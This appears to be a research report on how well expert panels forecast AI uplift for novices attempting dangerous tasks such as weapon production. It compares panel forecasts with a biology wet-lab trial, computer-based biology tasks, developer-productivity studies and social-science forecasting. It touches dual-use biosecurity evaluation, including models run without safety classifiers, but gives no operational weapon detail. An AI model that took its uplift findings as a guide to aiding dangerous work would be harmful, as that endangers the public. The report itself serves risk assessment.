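# Can expert panels reliably predict how much AI helps novices attempting dangerous tasks?

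## What expert panels are asked to estimate, and who uses the answers

In AI safety, *uplift* means how much an AI system's help changes a person's chance of completing a task. The tasks of concern could lead to serious harm, such as producing a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into a protected computer network. Much of the concern is about novices, who may have a motive but lack the training. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies committed to defining thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would define thresholds too. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers and governments to compare risks with an appropriate base case to distinguish minimal increases from substantial ones. For misuse by novices,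 that comparison requires an estimate of uplift.

Researchers can estimate how much AI helps novices with a dangerous task by running an experiment. They give some novices an AI system, withhold it from others, and count how many in each group succeed. They can also ask a panel of experts on the task. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect such judgments as numbers, with the uncertainty in each. It is much quicker than a trial, and developers, research institutes and risk modellers all use some form of it. It is less clear how far the resulting numbers can be trusted.

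### Uplift, baseline and novice

The baseline, p0, is the share of people who complete a task without AI, and p1 is the share who complete it with AI. Uplift is either the difference, p1 − p0, in percentage points, or the ratio, p1/p0.

The two versions can rank tasks differently. Suppose AI raises success from 2% to 6% on a hard task and from 40% to 46% on an easier one. The difference is larger for the easier task (6 points versus 4), but the ratio is much larger for the hard task (3 versus 1.15). This is partly because the ratio cannot exceed 1/p0, so a task that 40% of people already complete cannot have a ratio above 2.5.

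Whether the absolute or relative increase matters more depends on the decision. If a thousand people attempt each task, a 4-point rise means forty more successes whatever the baseline. Someone watching for when a nearly hopeless task becomes feasible will care more that the success rate tripled. The distinction also matters when comparing kinds of attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, notes that states and similarly resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because their baselines are already high, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms once they combine it with specialist staff and equipment.

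Published work reports AI's effect both as a ratio and as a difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the main result of a 2025 laboratory trial as a ratio of success rates, and the cyber models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) give a ratio of total risk. Other risk estimates start from a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science undergraduates able to do a dangerous task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting effects in their original units as well as in standardised form. That seems right, and for a panel it means stating both success rates, p0 and p1, because a ratio of 3 could describe a rise from 1% to 3% or from 10% to 30%.

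According to the same guidelines, OpenAI has also used "uplift" for changes in performance between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the word a misnomer because it suggests improvement, and some trials find that AI does not help. In this report, uplift can be zero or negative.

In most trials, the "without AI" group is an internet-only group, whose members can search the web but not consult a large language model (LLM), while members of the LLM group can do both. This baseline changes over time. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies, and several said it has become hard to define "no AI" now that AI is built into ordinary software. A panel cannot estimate p0 without knowing which tools the comparison group has.

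Organisations also disagree about who counts as a novice. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written partly at the UK AI Security Institute, defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. One of Anthropic's thresholds for its Claude models concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For biology, Amazon's researchers define a novice as someone with at least one college-level course but no completed degree, which excludes the new biology graduates whom Anthropic's threshold covers.

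### Three uses of expert judgment

Amazon's definition comes from a study in which experts graded what novices wrote. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts draft plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a model that Amazon had not yet released, some used internet search, and some worked first without the model and then with it. Four to six experts from a pool of 67 scored each plan for accuracy and completeness and estimated its probability of success, without knowing whether the model had been involved. The researchers counted uplift as material only if a score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, both when the model helped write a plan from scratch and when it helped revise an existing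 one. Only the radiological plans met that test, and Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before wider release.

Nobody carried out the plans, so the outcome in this design is another prediction rather than a measurement. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are "necessarily projective rather than empirically grounded". Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it cannot show that a plan rated at 20% would succeed one time in five. Anthropic has run trials of the same type, in which biodefence experts used a detailed rubric to grade plans that participants had up to two days to draft.

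Experts can also judge the model more directly, to help decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold. For the system card released with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. The specialists then rated the model's uplift from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide), and each scenario's feasibility from 0 to 3. The biology experts gave a median uplift score of 2. Of three chemistry experts, two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. These ratings contributed to Anthropic's finding that the model could not yet replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment,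 agreed with the finding but objected that it relied heavily on subjective evaluations by possibly fewer than ten experts.

That decision was about replacing experts. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. This precaution is a defensible way to choose safeguards, but it leaves the size of the uplift for novices unknown.

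Risk modellers need an estimate of how much AI helps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, calculates risk by multiplying how often attackers try, how likely an attempt is to get through all its steps, and how much harm a successful attempt does. It first estimates these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI. Because so little data exists on harm from AI misuse, experts then estimate how the numbers change with AI of a given capability. Each expert privately gives a best guess and a range, exchanges reasons with the others, and answers again, a procedure called IDEA. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a worked example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards suffice, also includes surveyed expert judgments among its inputs. It calculates the difference between the risk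 with an AI assistant deployed and the risk without it. In a multiplication like SaferAI's, if a panel's estimate of a novice's chance of success is twice the true value, the estimated risk doubles too, and no later step corrects the error.

### Why ask a panel at all

Uplift trials are slow. Hong and colleagues needed 153 novices and 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks to test one set of models on five tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, notes that a well-powered uplift study needs a large sample and that the experiments are often long. The results of an old trial do not automatically apply to a new model, and a researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that nobody can rerun human participants the way they can rerun a benchmark. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not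 push the frontier because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

An expert panel can at least consider the people who would actually attempt the task and the task as a whole, neither of which a trial can test directly. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they study students or professionals and hope that the differences do not matter too much. They cannot let anyone finish a real weapon, and they have to narrow an open-ended task to one or two routes. A null result on one route does not rule out uplift on another.

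Panelists are experts who must predict how novices will perform, and knowing more about the task may not help them do that. A virologist may no longer remember which step beginners fail at, or may assume that a beginner cannot recover from a mistake when many would. Psychologists call this tendency of experts to misjudge how novices will perform the curse of expertise, and experiments on it give reason to take this concern seriously.

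### The examination parallel

Examination boards have faced a version of this problem for decades. To set a pass mark, many use a procedure that the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. Judges who know the subject imagine a borderline candidate (Angoff's "minimally acceptable person") who is just competent enough to pass. In the usual version, described in *Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006), each judge pictures 100 such candidates and estimates what percentage would answer each test item correctly. A judge's pass mark is the sum of these percentages, written as proportions, and the panel's pass mark is the average across judges.

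Take a made-up test of three items and two judges:

| Item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Panel average | Actual rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 85% | 70% | +15 |
| B | 70% | 60% | 65% | 35% | +30 |
| C | 50% | 40% | 45% | 50% | −5 |

Judge 1's pass mark is 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.50 = 2.10 and Judge 2's is 1.80. The panel's pass mark is the average, 1.95, so a candidate needs two correct answers out of three.

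An uplift panel's task is similar to the Angoff method of setting passing scores, in which experts estimate how likely a borderline candidate is to answer each test item correctly. The panel instead estimates how likely a novice is to complete each step of a task. Research on the Angoff method is the closest thing to a long record of experts predicting the success rates of people less able than themselves. Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), a teaching module for test developers, describes the method as the most rigorously researched and widely used procedure of its type.

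The parallel is limited because an examination item takes minutes and has fixed wording and a fixed correct answer, while a dangerous task can take weeks, allows many routes, and may leave room for argument about what counts as finishing. Examinations also produce results that can be compared with the judges' estimates, but most dangerous tasks have no such results. Cizek notes that test developers often have real item difficulties to show the judges before they finish. This check can still be rough because, as Ricker observes, figures for borderline candidates alone are often missing.

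A pass mark is a policy about how much competence is enough, not a prediction, and by the 1990s many specialists had stopped believing that there was a true pass mark to find. Only the item estimate, which can be right or wrong, carries over to uplift. But Cizek reports that a 1993 study for the US National Academy of Education called the procedure "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges may be unable to form and keep a clear idea of the borderline candidate. If so, the problem is at least as serious for uplift panels, because most examiners have taught real students near the pass mark, while few biosecurity experts have watched a novice attempt anything like the task in question.

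### Two kinds of accuracy

The last two columns of the table show how to score a panel once real results exist. *Level accuracy* is how close the estimated success rates are to the actual ones. One measure is bias, the average signed error. Here it is (15 + 30 − 5)/3, or about +13 points, so the panel overestimated the candidates' success rates on average. Another measure is mean absolute error, which ignores the signs and is (15 + 30 + 5)/3, or about 17 points. Bias can be small even when the individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

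*Ranking accuracy* is how well the estimates order the items from easiest to hardest. The panel's order was A, B, C and the actual order was A, C, B. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders match, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (the same order). It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the gap between an item's two ranks. Here the gaps are 0, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

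A panel can rank items correctly and still misjudge the rates themselves. Had the actual rates been 45%, 25% and 5%, the panel's estimates would have had a correlation of 1 with them, even though every estimate was 40 points too high. Ricker makes the same criticism of the examination literature, where studies often report correlations as if they measured how closely estimates match results. A correct ranking may be enough for someone choosing which step of a task to guard most closely, but a risk model requires accurate estimates of the rates.

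Uplift adds a complication because it compares two estimates that may share an error. Suppose a panel expects 20% of novices to succeed without AI and 30% with it, when the true figures are 5% and 15%. Both estimates are 15 points too high, so the 10-point difference between them is correct, but their ratio is 1.5 when it should be 3.

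## How panel forecasts compared with measured results

Few teams have measured uplift in hands-on work, so few forecasts of it can be checked. The most direct comparison comes from a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran for Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. In August 2025, before the results were in, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 77 people to forecast the outcome.

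### The laboratory trial

From June to August 2025, 153 people worked for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to the internet-only group and 77 to the LLM group, which could also use the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone and received goals rather than instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose their own materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

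The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring out small volumes of liquid, and the last was measuring a quantity of RNA. The three core tasks in between were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, so the main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three. The table combines the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, with the ratios in the full paper.

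| Task | Internet-only group | LLM group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

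Four of the 77 people in the LLM group completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet-only group. The LLM group did better on most individual tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive, where the p-value (the chance of a gap at least that large if AI made no difference) was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, with 80% of the LLM group succeeding compared with 63% of the internet-only group, and the p-value was 0.025. LLM users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

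Success and failure are crude measures when most people fail, so Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. At every step except the final step of assembling DNA, a larger share of the LLM group than of the group without LLM access got that far. (Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17 steps, rather than 21 of 22.) This overstates the evidence because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the fourth, so one strong participant is counted several times. A statistical model of how far each person got handles this better, and it gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that LLM access helped, depending on the task.

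Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added a second model after the fact that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best reading of the trial is that LLMs gave a modest benefit, but it did not establish this.

### What the forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the Institute's survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters. Superforecasters have a measured record of accurate forecasts but usually no special knowledge of the subject. Each of the 77 forecasters predicted what percentage of each group of novices would complete all three core tasks.

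The median forecast was 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the LLM group. Superforecasters came closest to the measured results, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest away, with medians of 30% and 40%. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Parry and colleagues describe this ordering as robust, but none of the four comparisons below was significant at the 0.05 level. Comparing the virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.065 for forecasts about the LLM group and 0.179 for forecasts about the internet-only group. Comparing superforecasters with the two kinds of expert combined gave 0.239 and 0.727, respectively. These t-tests compared means, while the headline figures are medians, so a few extreme answers may have hidden a real gap between typical members of the groups.

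The Institute also ran a bootstrap, which avoids that problem. It redraws the sample of forecasters many times, letting the same person appear more than once, and recalculates the medians each time. Superforecasters had the lowest median, biosecurity experts the next lowest and virologists the highest in "more than 75%" of the redraws.

The evidence that virologists were the least accurate group is stronger than the evidence that superforecasters were the most accurate. Parry and colleagues scored all 77 forecasters on 12 questions whose answers had become known. The most accurate fifth were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, 15 forecasters chosen at random would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. However, Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of a fifth was arbitrary, and 17 virologists are too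 few to represent their profession.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists performed about equally well overall.

### Error about the baseline and error about AI

A forecast for the LLM group can go wrong because the forecaster misjudges novices or because the forecaster misjudges what AI adds. If p0 and p1 are the measured success rates, as before, and f0 and f1 are the forecasts of them, then

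f1 − p1 = (f0 − p0) + [(f1 − f0) − (p1 − p0)].

The first term on the right is the baseline error. The second is the effect error, which is the forecast uplift minus the measured uplift. The measured uplift here was −1.4 percentage points. The table applies this equation to the published medians. It also includes the success rates the trial team assumed when deciding how many participants to recruit.

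| Source of forecast | Without AI | With AI | Baseline error (points) | Effect error (points) | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +5.4 | +16.4 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | +1.6 | +9.4 | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity and virology experts combined | 20% | 40% | +13.4 | +21.4 | 2.0 |
| Virologists alone | 30% | 40% | +23.4 | +11.4 | 1.3 |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +12.2 | +23.0 | 2.1 |
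| Measured | 6.6% | 5.2% | | | 0.8 |

The virologists overestimated the LLM group's success rate by 35 points, and two-thirds of that error came from overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed with a search engine. They expected AI to add fairly little, with median forecasts implying that it would multiply the success rate by 1.3, the lowest ratio in the table. The superforecasters were almost right about novices without AI, and most of their 11-point error about the LLM group came from expecting AI to double the success rate.

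The virologists, whose forecasts of p0 and p1 were the least accurate, expected the smallest effect from AI as a ratio. In percentage points, they expected slightly more uplift (10) than the superforecasters did (8). Their ratio is low partly because their baseline forecast is high. These figures also come from group medians, and the ratio of two medians may differ from the ratio a typical virologist had in mind. A panel can avoid this ambiguity by recording each member's two estimates as a pair.

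A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, recalled that the ability of novices without AI had been "a major point of disagreement" beforehand. The baseline forecasts are consistent with this, ranging from 8% among superforecasters to 30% among virologists. The two groups' estimates of the uplift were close, at 8 and 10 points, so a risk modeller who had asked only for the uplift would have concluded that the groups agreed.

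The trial team's planning assumption covers each core task separately. The team had run pilot tests and consulted experts, so it knew these tasks better than any outside panel could.

| Core task | Assumed, without and with AI | Measured, without and with AI | Assumed uplift | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping cells alive | 53% → 58% | 55% → 69% | +5 | +14 |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% → 85.5% | 18% → 16% | +27 | −3 |
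| Producing a virus | 42% → 63% | 12% → 18% | +21 | +6 |

The assumed baseline for keeping cells alive was within about two points of the measured result, although Hong and colleagues elsewhere describe success at this task as much higher than anticipated. The other two baselines were too high by 40 and 30 points. The trial's rules may explain part of the gap for producing a virus, since participants could not attempt that task until they had succeeded with cells.

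The measured order of uplift across the three tasks was the reverse of what the team had assumed. The team expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, which is largely a matter of choosing the right sequences and materials and so seems suited to a language model. But the models often got these wrong, and novices could not tell. The team expected little help with keeping cells alive, which depends on manual technique and a trained eye, but the LLM group gained most on that task. Someone who relied on these expectations to decide which step of this workflow to guard would have picked the wrong one, though three tasks with wide intervals cannot prove that experts misjudge where AI helps.

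### What nine completers can refute

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, so chance could easily have changed the result. How much the trial counts against the forecasts depends on which figure is tested.

In the group without AI, 5 of 76 participants succeeded. The 95% interval for that rate is 2.8% to 14.5%, calculated by the Wilson method, which Hong and colleagues used for single proportions. The superforecasters' forecast of 8% and the overall median of 12% fall inside that interval, while the virologists' 30% and the combined experts' 20% are well above it. In the LLM group, 4 of 77 succeeded, which gives an interval of 2.0% to 12.6%. Every median forecast for that group was above this range, including the superforecasters' 16%. The trial therefore refutes the belief that a fifth or more of such novices would succeed in eight weeks without AI, and the belief that a quarter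 would succeed with the models of mid-2025.

The interval for the ratio, however, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which covers every ratio the forecasts imply. By Hong and colleagues' calculation, a trial of this size with this baseline would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with LLMs, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling. The team had planned for a 90% chance of detecting the effect it expected, but it overestimated the baseline, which left the trial too small for its main question.

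The interval for the difference, −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, excludes the 8, 10 and 15 points that the forecasters' medians imply. The forecasters therefore overestimated how many more novices would succeed with AI, at least in this laboratory in 2025. They may still have been right about the factor by which AI multiplies a novice's chances, because the baseline success rate was low. Doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points, which is within the interval, whereas doubling a rate of 20% would add 20 points, which is well outside it. Hong and colleagues' pooled model estimates the factor at 1.32 for the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' medians imply almost exactly the same factor, but the interval is so wide that the match may be luck.

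The Institute resurveyed most of its forecasters once they knew the results, and as a group they slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak.

### Novices working at a computer

All these forecasts overestimated uplift, but a second study of biology novices shows why applying a fixed discount to every panel's estimate would be unsafe.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that they could work on entirely at a computer. Some problems were short questions, others involved coding, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. As in the Active Site trial, participants had several leading models from mid-2025 in one condition and only the internet in the other. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between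 the two conditions on the written questions. The other 47, who could program, worked in only one condition and usually did a single task.

Novices with LLMs were, in the paper's words, 4.16 times more accurate. The interval given for this figure (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, and an odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them, a ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices averaged 5% without LLMs and 28% with them, while experts without LLMs averaged 22%. The only task set without a gain was a long virology design problem (58% without LLMs, 53% with them). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem at the start, so no one had to search for it.

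Zhang and colleagues compare these scores with those of experts and of models working alone. They report no forecast of the uplift in their main text, so we cannot judge from it how well a panel would have predicted the result. If the 77 forecasters had applied the ratio of about 2 from their laboratory forecasts, their estimate would have been too low.

In one recorded forecast, however, most participants underestimated how quickly the models themselves would improve. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would reach various capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the test on which Zhang and colleagues' novices later improved so much. Most participants expected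 this after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it. A second capability, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

In the same survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Someone who accepted the 0.3% estimate and the expected date would have assumed several more years at the lower risk. The superforecasters' expected date was about as late as the experts'.

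The two surveys put different questions to different people, but together they suggest a pattern of underestimating what models know and overestimating how much they help novices. One group of forecasters expected models to learn what experts know much later than the models did. Another group expected such models to help novices with physical work more than they did. The models' high test scores were public by the time the second group made its forecasts, and may have raised them. A panel estimating uplift on a real task needs to consider how much a capable model helps a person succeed, and benchmark scores are weak evidence of that.

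### Software developers

Forecasts of AI's effect were even further off in a trial with no novices, so the difficulty of imagining a novice may not fully explain why the laboratory forecasts failed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, nearly all of which were randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

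Before seeing the result, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts read a detailed description of the study and predicted its outcome, with payment for accuracy. The economists expected tasks to take 39% less time with AI, and the machine-learning experts expected 38% less. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, almost twice as long as either group had predicted.

The developers did not do much better. They forecast that AI would cut their time on tasks by 24%, and after weeks of working with and without it, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Although they could not tell whether AI was helping, they were good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their time predictions for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without.

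Experience had more influence on the novices in the Active Site trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, the LLM group's opinion of the help they were getting fell. The internet-only group, without that experience, grew more convinced that an LLM would have helped them.

METR revised its findings after a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably saves the most time for those developers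 and on those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

If a panel's estimate feeds into a decision about a particular model, it has to be accurate for that model, even if later models might match the forecast. Being early may be a fair defence of a forecast about what AI will eventually do, but these experts knew which tools and which kind of project they were forecasting.

The averages may also hide large differences between tasks and between developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on a forum, gives an overall speed-up of 6% and estimates from 5% to 25% depending on context. It deliberately uses some assumptions that favour high speed-ups, to explore how much the missing people and tasks might matter.

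People's reports of their own gains remain much higher than anything METR has measured. In a survey published in May 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed from AI (METR, 2026). Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. That estimate is of value rather than speed, and the survey respondents were not the people in the trial. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew how much such impressions had differed from earlier measurements.

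### Treatment effects in social science

Few uplift trials have forecasts, but social scientists have collected forecasts of experimental results on a much larger scale. Their forecasters also predict how much an intervention will change what people do. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024 on a website where people predict the results of studies. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts.

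The forecasters overestimated the effects on average, as Hong and colleagues note when discussing their own surprise. The average forecast was still "quite predictive" of the actual effect: interventions with higher forecasts tended to have larger effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the study's field did not improve accuracy further. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that people who forecast one study accurately tended to do well on others, and they could identify a group of consistently good forecasters.

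This supports the less obvious findings of the Active Site comparison, where knowing the subject did not improve forecasts either and the people with a record of good forecasts had the lowest errors. It also gives some reason to trust a panel's comparisons between interventions more than its absolute figures, though the comparisons can also be wrong, as they were when the planning assumptions for the laboratory tasks had the order reversed.

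Bowen (2022) reached a harsher conclusion in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*. He compared the predictions of 640 professional behavioural scientists, taken from five studies, with those of simple rules and models, such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". The scientists never predicted better than these and often did worse. They too overestimated how well interventions work.

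Bowen's result need not conflict with DellaVigna and Vivalt's. Suppose three interventions have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a forecaster predicts 5, 7 and 9. The forecaster ranks them correctly but is off by 5 points on average, while someone who predicted zero every time would be off by only 2. Averaging also helps reconcile the results, because DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding about predictiveness concerns the average forecast, in which individual errors partly cancel.

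Predicting no effect is a useful baseline for judging an uplift panel because it takes no effort. In the Active Site trial, this prediction would have been off by 1.4 points, while every median forecast of AI's effect was off by at least 9. In the developer trial, it would have been off by 19 points, compared with nearly 60 for the experts. On Zhang and colleagues' computer-based problems, however, it would have missed a more than threefold increase in accuracy, and an AI developer who relied on it would have underestimated what novices could do with models already on sale.

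## Choosing the panel: how knowing a subject distorts estimates of novices

The virologists, who knew the most about the task and would be the obvious choice for a panel, made the largest errors in the Active Site comparison. But they may have differed from the other forecasters in more than their knowledge. Experiments can isolate the effect of knowledge, because researchers can teach people some answers, withhold others, and compare the estimates.

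### Why experts misjudge beginners

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explain that practice changes how a person does a task. Beginners follow explicit instructions slowly and with effort, and distractions easily disrupt them. After enough repetition the steps become automatic, and experts then struggle to describe what they are doing. Researchers who tried to build computer models of expert judgment found that experts' accounts of their methods were often incomplete or wrong. Larrick and Feiler conclude that greater expertise takes people further from the novice's point of view and may make them worse teachers.

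Experts' memories of being novices are a poor way to correct this distortion. Hindsight bias leads people who have learned how something turned out to exaggerate how much they knew beforehand. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, treat this bias as the curse of knowledge applied to one's own past. They cite evidence that after public discussions of medical cases, doctors tend to think the diseases were easier to diagnose than they actually were. A virologist who tries to remember being a beginner may likewise underestimate how hard the work was.

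### A model of the curse

Camerer and colleagues put the problem into a formula:

estimate = w × (what the informed person knows) + (1 − w) × (what an uninformed person would think)

The value of w ranges from 0, for people who can set their knowledge aside completely, to 1, for people who assume that everyone knows what they know. Suppose a company earned $4 per share, and people who had not seen that figure would guess $3 on average. Someone who knows the figure and has to predict that average should say $3. If they say $3.40, their w is 0.4.

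To measure w, Camerer and colleagues had 51 business students read investors' reports on eight real companies and predict each company's earnings for 1980. Other students saw the same reports plus the actual earnings, and earned money if they estimated the first group's average prediction to within 10%. Of these students, 32 worked alone, and 13 of the 32 were told the correct average after each company. Another 18, in two groups of nine, also traded an asset that paid out the first group's average prediction, so anyone swayed by the actual earnings risked trading at a bad price.

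The estimates of students who worked alone leaned towards the actual earnings, so their w was above 0. Learning the right answer after each company did not reduce this bias. Trading reduced it by about half, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Market prices still settled at levels that ruled out a w of 0. Camerer and colleagues report w separately for each company, and a value measured on company earnings would not transfer to a biology panel anyway.

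Another 31 students guessed the first group's predictions without seeing the actual earnings, and their guesses showed no consistent bias. This is good evidence that knowing the earnings caused the error, since the students were otherwise similar and did the same task.

Trading probably helped because the less biased traders were slightly more active than the rest. When asked afterwards, traders also showed a fair idea of how they ranked. A panel that weights every member's answer equally gives its less biased members no extra influence.

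The formula concerns what other people believe, but it is easy to extend to whether they succeed. Let e be a specialist's own success rate at a step, p the novices' rate, and f the specialist's estimate of p. Then f = we + (1 − w)p, and the error is

f − p = w(e − p).

The estimate is too high whenever the specialist is better than the novices, and the error is largest for steps that specialists find easy and novices find hard. Here are two invented steps, with a w of 0.3:

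| | Specialist's own rate | Novices' actual rate | Specialist's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 95% | 15% | 39% |
| Step B | 30% | 20% | 23% |

Step A is harder for novices, but the specialist judges it to be much easier than the other step. A w that is the same on every step can therefore reduce ranking accuracy as well as level accuracy.

The extended formula also has a surprising consequence for uplift. If w and e are the same with and without AI, the specialist's own success rate cancels out of the difference:

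f1 − f0 = (1 − w)(p1 − p0).

The curse of knowledge alone would make specialists understate uplift. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 10% to 25%, the specialist's own rate is 90%, and w, the weight the specialist gives that rate when estimating novices' success, is 0.3. The specialist would then estimate that novices succeed 34% of the time without AI and 44.5% with it. The difference shrinks from 15 points to 10.5, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.3.

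As the curse of knowledge predicts, the virologists' forecasts for the Active Site trial had a high baseline and a low ratio of success with AI to success without it. But they overstated the uplift in percentage points. The curse cannot explain that, so the virologists must also have been wrong about what AI adds. Dividing their forecast uplift by 1 − w to correct for the curse would have raised it further above the measured result.

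### How long beginners take

The term "curse of expertise" comes from a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds of people learning to use a cell phone for tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. OpenSesame's *Want To Share Your Expertise?*, a blog post for online course creators, reports that experts in the study underestimated how long beginners would take, and that the underestimate grew with expertise.

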